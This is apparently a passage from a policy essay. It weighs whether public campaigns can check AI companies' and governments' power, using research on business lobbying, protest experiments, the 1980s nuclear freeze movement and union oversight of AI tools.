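None of this research covered billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The 0.56 figure for interest groups is more relevant to AI, and the dispute over income groups barely affects it. But it is an average across issues that voters followed closely and issues they had never heard of, and the premise concerns only the latter.

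Culpepper comes closer to testing it in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which studies the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters follow. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, business elites generally got the rules they preferred, whatever elected officials or mass parties wanted. Culpepper attributes this to managers' superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and thinks campaign donations matter less.

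If that holds for AI, the super PACs are a smaller part of the industry's influence than their budgets suggest. House Speaker Mike Johnson showed this kind of deference when he said Congress was less qualified than AI developers to write the rules. The state laws on frontier AI also fit the argument, since legislators rewrote them to meet industry objections while few voters were following. So the first premise is mostly sound, provided it claims only that industry has a large advantage when the public isn't watching. Companies still lose some policy fights that get little public attention, especially against other companies.

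### What attention changes

Culpepper also argues that business loses power as an issue becomes more salient, and uses executive pay as his example of a salient issue. A much larger study by Mark A. Smith supports this. American Affairs reports that Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite American business are often the ones voters notice, which gives politicians a reason to resist.

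These comparisons are between issues, though, which differ in more than how much attention they get. People may notice an issue because they are already angry with the companies involved, and the companies might have lost because of that anger even without the added attention. To measure what a campaign adds, researchers need an accident or lottery that gives some places more campaigning than others.

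*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to estimate the effects of the rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people at home in some places. After accounting for how likely rain was in each place, the economists could treat whether it rained that day as chance and compare areas that differed mainly in turnout. Areas with dry weather ended up with a stronger local movement, representatives who voted more conservatively in Congress and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. They estimated that each extra protester led to roughly seven to fourteen extra Republican votes.

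In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get phone calls from constituents supporting a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

If calls had the same effect on 20 undecided US senators, two or three more would vote the way the callers wanted. That could decide a close vote, but it would not be enough to end a filibuster in the new Senate, where Democrats will be four votes short. The true effect on senators is probably smaller, because they hear from far more people than a state legislator does, and no rich industry was lobbying against the anti-bullying bill. The Tea Party also had advantages such as sympathetic television coverage and a party to vote for, while people worried about a company or president using AI to seize power have no obvious candidate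 to support.

Both studies support the second premise by showing that pressure works, but they don't show that it works against business. The Tea Party wanted less regulation. An AI company can also pay to find sympathetic constituents and connect them to their senator's office.

Companies can also try to keep an issue quiet. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a collection of studies inspired by Culpepper, says that issues become salient because people make them so, and that businesses have several strategies for preventing this. Looking back after a decade of populist politics, Culpepper thought quiet politics was "alive and well". AI as a whole may now be too prominent to become a quiet issue again, but the definition of a "covered model" in a federal bill could easily remain one. Voters who force Congress to pass a law may have stopped paying attention by the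 time officials decide how to interpret it.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s drew a great deal of public attention to a dangerous technology. In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the freeze that November, and by March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings had done the same. In June up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. By the end of 1982, voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on the freeze had backed it.

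The campaign did less well in Congress. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats. Amendments had weakened the resolution, which wasn't binding, and within weeks the House also voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

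*The Day After*, the film about nuclear war that AI campaigners would like to imitate, came out three weeks after the Senate voted on the resolution. It can't have helped the resolution through Congress, though it may have affected what people thought about nuclear weapons.

American policy did change. Reagan's government began talks on long-range weapons in 1982, he spoke much more warmly of peace with the Soviet Union from early 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. But Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was far keener on disarmament than earlier Soviet leaders. The movement probably made negotiating more attractive to Reagan, but it's much harder to say that there would have been no treaty without it.

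The campaigns against data centres have followed a similar path, from town meetings to state ballots and large majorities. The freeze suggests that politicians can respond to such majorities by endorsing a cause while still funding what it opposes. Members of Congress could do the same with AI by passing a resolution on human control and then paying for more surveillance software.

The comparison is flawed, and in some respects the nuclear freeze looks like the easier campaign. Its demand fitted into one sentence and it was clear which two governments had to act, whereas concern about AI and power has several possible culprits. Those governments also owned the weapons, while AI companies have investors, business customers and hundreds of millions of users who would object if the products disappeared. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that Americans could picture a nuclear war because of Hiroshima.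 There has been no AI-driven power grab to serve as a similar example.

In other ways, AI campaigners have an easier task than the nuclear freeze movement did. The freeze required Soviet agreement, but Congress would not need China's agreement to stop federal agencies from buying Americans' personal data. AI companies also depend on building permits, employees and customers, and a campaign can put any of these at risk, while hardly anyone outside the government could obstruct the MX missile.

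Nuclear weapons also didn't make voters or workers any less necessary, so the peace movement could lose in 1983 and still have as much leverage in 1987. People who believe the fourth premise don't think a campaign about AI can count on keeping its leverage after a defeat.

### Turning pressure towards power

Campaigners have two main ideas about how everyday complaints could lead to control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues want to start with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test. They expect people worried about these to give AI more weight as a political issue, creating "policy demand" for structural measures against its risks. They also think many people already see AI as part of a system that works for the rich and makes everyone else's life less secure. In their survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average.

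The AI Now Institute describes the issue as "a fight about power, not progress" and wants campaigners to do the same. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, it recommends starting from harm that people can see. It argues that the most prominent warnings, about technical bias and extinction, have little to do with most people's material lives. Its suggested targets in 2025 included data centres and companies that use personal data to set individual prices and wages. AI Now wants campaigners to name the companies' power as the cause from the beginning, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues expect structural demands to follow once people care.

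Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other. In the message test, inequality did worse than jobs or children, which is some reason to start with jobs or children. But a popular opening message won't help check power if people are satisfied before the campaign raises the issue of power. A parent who is frightened by chatbots may want only age checks. Age checks might even suit the largest companies, which can afford them more easily than start-ups can.

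Other complaints lead more directly to a check on power. If people object to shops using software to identify desperate customers and charge them more, the obvious remedy is to ban that use of personal data. By early 2025, legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois had proposed bans on setting prices or wages this way. A ban would also give companies one less reason to collect the data, so there would be less for anyone to misuse.

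The best examples of mobilisation in AI Now's report come from labour unions, in Andrea Dehlendorf's chapter. At Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare provider, nurses stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. They also got a committee to oversee how the company used the system. In Pennsylvania, a union of public employees and Governor Josh Shapiro agreed on a board of workers to oversee generative AI tools in state government. The nurses' story comes from their own union, and each arrangement covers a single employer. Still, both began with ordinary complaints about work and gave people outside the AI industry a say in how others use its products, which none of the new state laws on frontier AI does.

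Another of AI Now's targets, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), is closely related to the central worry about replacing officials. In 2025, DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, dismissed large numbers of federal workers. AI Now cites reports that DOGE planned to use AI to judge whose jobs were "mission critical". A campaign about DOGE could begin with lost jobs and worse public services and still be about power from the start, because the dismissed workers might one day have refused an unlawful order. It would also be a campaign against Trump and Musk, so many Republicans would ignore it.

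The third premise holds when the demand would itself limit what a company or government can do. It is doubtful when a campaign depends on supporters taking up a second, more abstract demand after winning the first. Organisers can reduce the risk that supporters will stop at the first demand by choosing the law or contract they want before choosing the message.

### Whether the public is losing leverage

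Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that labour gives people leverage because nobody can take it from them without locking them up. She fears that votes will count for less once AI has made that labour unnecessary.

Retired people are a problem for the simplest version of this argument. Most of them don't work, yet American politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because retired people vote in large numbers. But the government still depends on taxes from people who work, many of whom are the pensioners' children, and there has never been a country in which nearly everyone was in a pensioner's position.

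The public's leverage could also rise before it falls. Hadshar notes that if AI tools help large numbers of people coordinate, the majority might become more powerful than ever. That would weaken the case for mobilising quickly, but it would also make a campaign more likely to succeed.

People who argue for urgency should be able to say what would show that they are right. Several things are measurable, although each could mislead:

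| What to measure | Sign that leverage is falling | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers keep operating with AI and concede less | Weak unions or a recession |
| Government revenue | Taxes on wages shrink as a share of the total | New taxes on companies |
| Staff in policing, immigration and the military | Fewer people carry out the same operations | Budget cuts or contractors |
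| Legislators' response to calls | Calls change fewer votes than they used to | Stronger party discipline |

Strikes may give the earliest warning. In 2023, Hollywood writers and actors went on strike and won some contractual protection against AI. A studio that kept releasing new films during a similar strike would be good evidence for the premise. The last row matters most for politics, and researchers could track it by repeating the Michigan experiment every few years, with separate results for districts where AI has replaced many workers. A rise in unemployment wouldn't be enough evidence, since unemployed people can be very effective politically.

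Even if leverage is falling, acting at once isn't always best. Suppose campaigners today have a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right demand and a 20 per cent chance of winning whatever they demand, which gives them a 10 per cent chance of winning something useful. In two years they might know enough to choose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be better unless their chance of winning had dropped below 12.5 per cent. These numbers are made up, but disagreements about urgency are usually about how much campaigners would learn by waiting and how far their chance of winning would fall, and nobody has good estimates of either.

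The premise also creates a difficulty for its supporters, because if the public eventually loses its leverage, a future government could repeal or ignore whatever a campaign wins now. An ordinary law on safety reports would give little protection. The argument therefore gives much less support to a general campaign for "regulating AI" than to measures that preserve the public's leverage, such as requiring human officers to make arrests, or that give several institutions the means to resist one another. Hadshar likes the idea of giving more than one branch of government access to the best AI systems.

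### Party politics and badly chosen demands

A mass campaign could turn AI into one party's cause, as happened with climate change, and the other party would then oppose whatever the campaign wanted. Tran responds with the idea of an "unlikely coalition", the historian Thomas Sugrue's term for allies who share no ideology but have the same stake in a crisis. Her example is a 1940s meatpacking union in which Black and white workers joined forces to fight for better pay and conditions, even though employers had exploited the divisions between them. She sees the beginnings of a similar coalition in the agreement between Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders that technology companies need restraining.

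That coalition has worked best at blocking measures. People can vote against preemption for different reasons, but to pass a law they have to agree on a text. When Tran wrote, Hawley was proposing audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists, while Sanders was proposing a tax on automation. With a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, a campaign that only one party supports is unlikely to produce a federal law before 2029. This objection applies less to state laws and union contracts.

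Another worry is that an angry public will demand crude measures, such as an unenforceable ban or an off switch, without asking who would control the switch. Advocates answer that voters only have to make the issue impossible to ignore, and that experts can draft the rules. California came close to this after Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in 2024, when experts he had convened made recommendations that shaped a milder law the next year.

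But the division of labour returns the important decisions to a small group negotiating in private, where Culpepper would expect industry to do well. Campaigners can protect themselves by publishing a short list of provisions they won't trade away, then telling supporters which legislators tried to remove them.

### Who gains from a campaign

Rival companies may use public alarm for their own purposes, and Anthropic's donations to Public First invite that suspicion. A policy can be right even if a company profits from it, but voters who already distrust AI companies may stop listening when they learn who is paying.

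One way to judge a campaign's independence is to see whether it ever supports policies its donors would strongly oppose. Tran wants Congress to separate chipmakers from cloud companies and cloud companies from AI developers, much as it once made railways give up their coal businesses. Amazon and Google both sell cloud computing and own stakes in Anthropic. A group that took Anthropic's money and still campaigned for this separation would have a fairly good answer to doubts about its independence.

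New rules can also strengthen the people they are supposed to restrain. Hadshar warns that oversight of developers could give officials more power. AI Now argues that systems of audits and risk assessments have often given more power to industry leaders. This may be because the cost of compliance is easier for large companies to absorb. A $2 million audit would take 10 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $20 billion.

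AI Now prefers what it calls bright-line rules, which forbid certain uses of AI or certain kinds of data collection. These rules work well for some risks. A law against buying personal data in bulk gives officials no new discretion, and a small company can comply by not buying the data. But a ban on secret loyalties in AI models means little unless somebody inspects the models. The best available answer is to split the inspections between several inspectors who don't report to the same person, though even that adds costs for small companies.

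### Waiting for proof and working quietly

Many people doubt that extreme power concentration will happen at all, and it seems irresponsible to frighten the public about something so uncertain. Campaigners would also lose much of their credibility if they raised a false alarm, for example by announcing that democracy would be over by 2030.

This objection is strong against mass campaigns about a distant takeover but weak against campaigns about surveillance, because agencies can already buy and analyse personal data on a large scale. Campaigners can also choose demands that would be worthwhile even if the worst forecasts are wrong. Protecting engineers who report hidden loyalties in AI systems would cost very little if no such loyalties existed, whereas a nationwide halt to data centres would cost a great deal.

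The last objection is that patient expert work achieves more than mobilising the public. Much of the work that would reduce the danger is technical, such as finding ways to detect hidden objectives in a model. Hadshar thinks some narrower groups may be more important checks on power than the general public, and she wonders how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. Helping such groups does not require a mass movement. Legislators may also be more willing to listen when an adviser brings them a problem before it has become partisan.

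The industry is also strongest at quiet work, and it has many more lobbyists than its critics have advisers. Experts can probably succeed without mass support when no powerful group objects. Developers may accept better tests for hidden loyalties, for example, because none of them wants an employee or a foreign government to tamper with its models. But the Pentagon and the immigration agencies will resist losing access to personal data, and cloud companies will fight any law that makes them sell their stakes in AI developers. Experts who want either change need voters behind them. Forsberg had worked at a research institute in Stockholm and knew arms control in detail, and she wrote a nuclear freeze proposal simple enough for a town meeting in Vermont to vote on.
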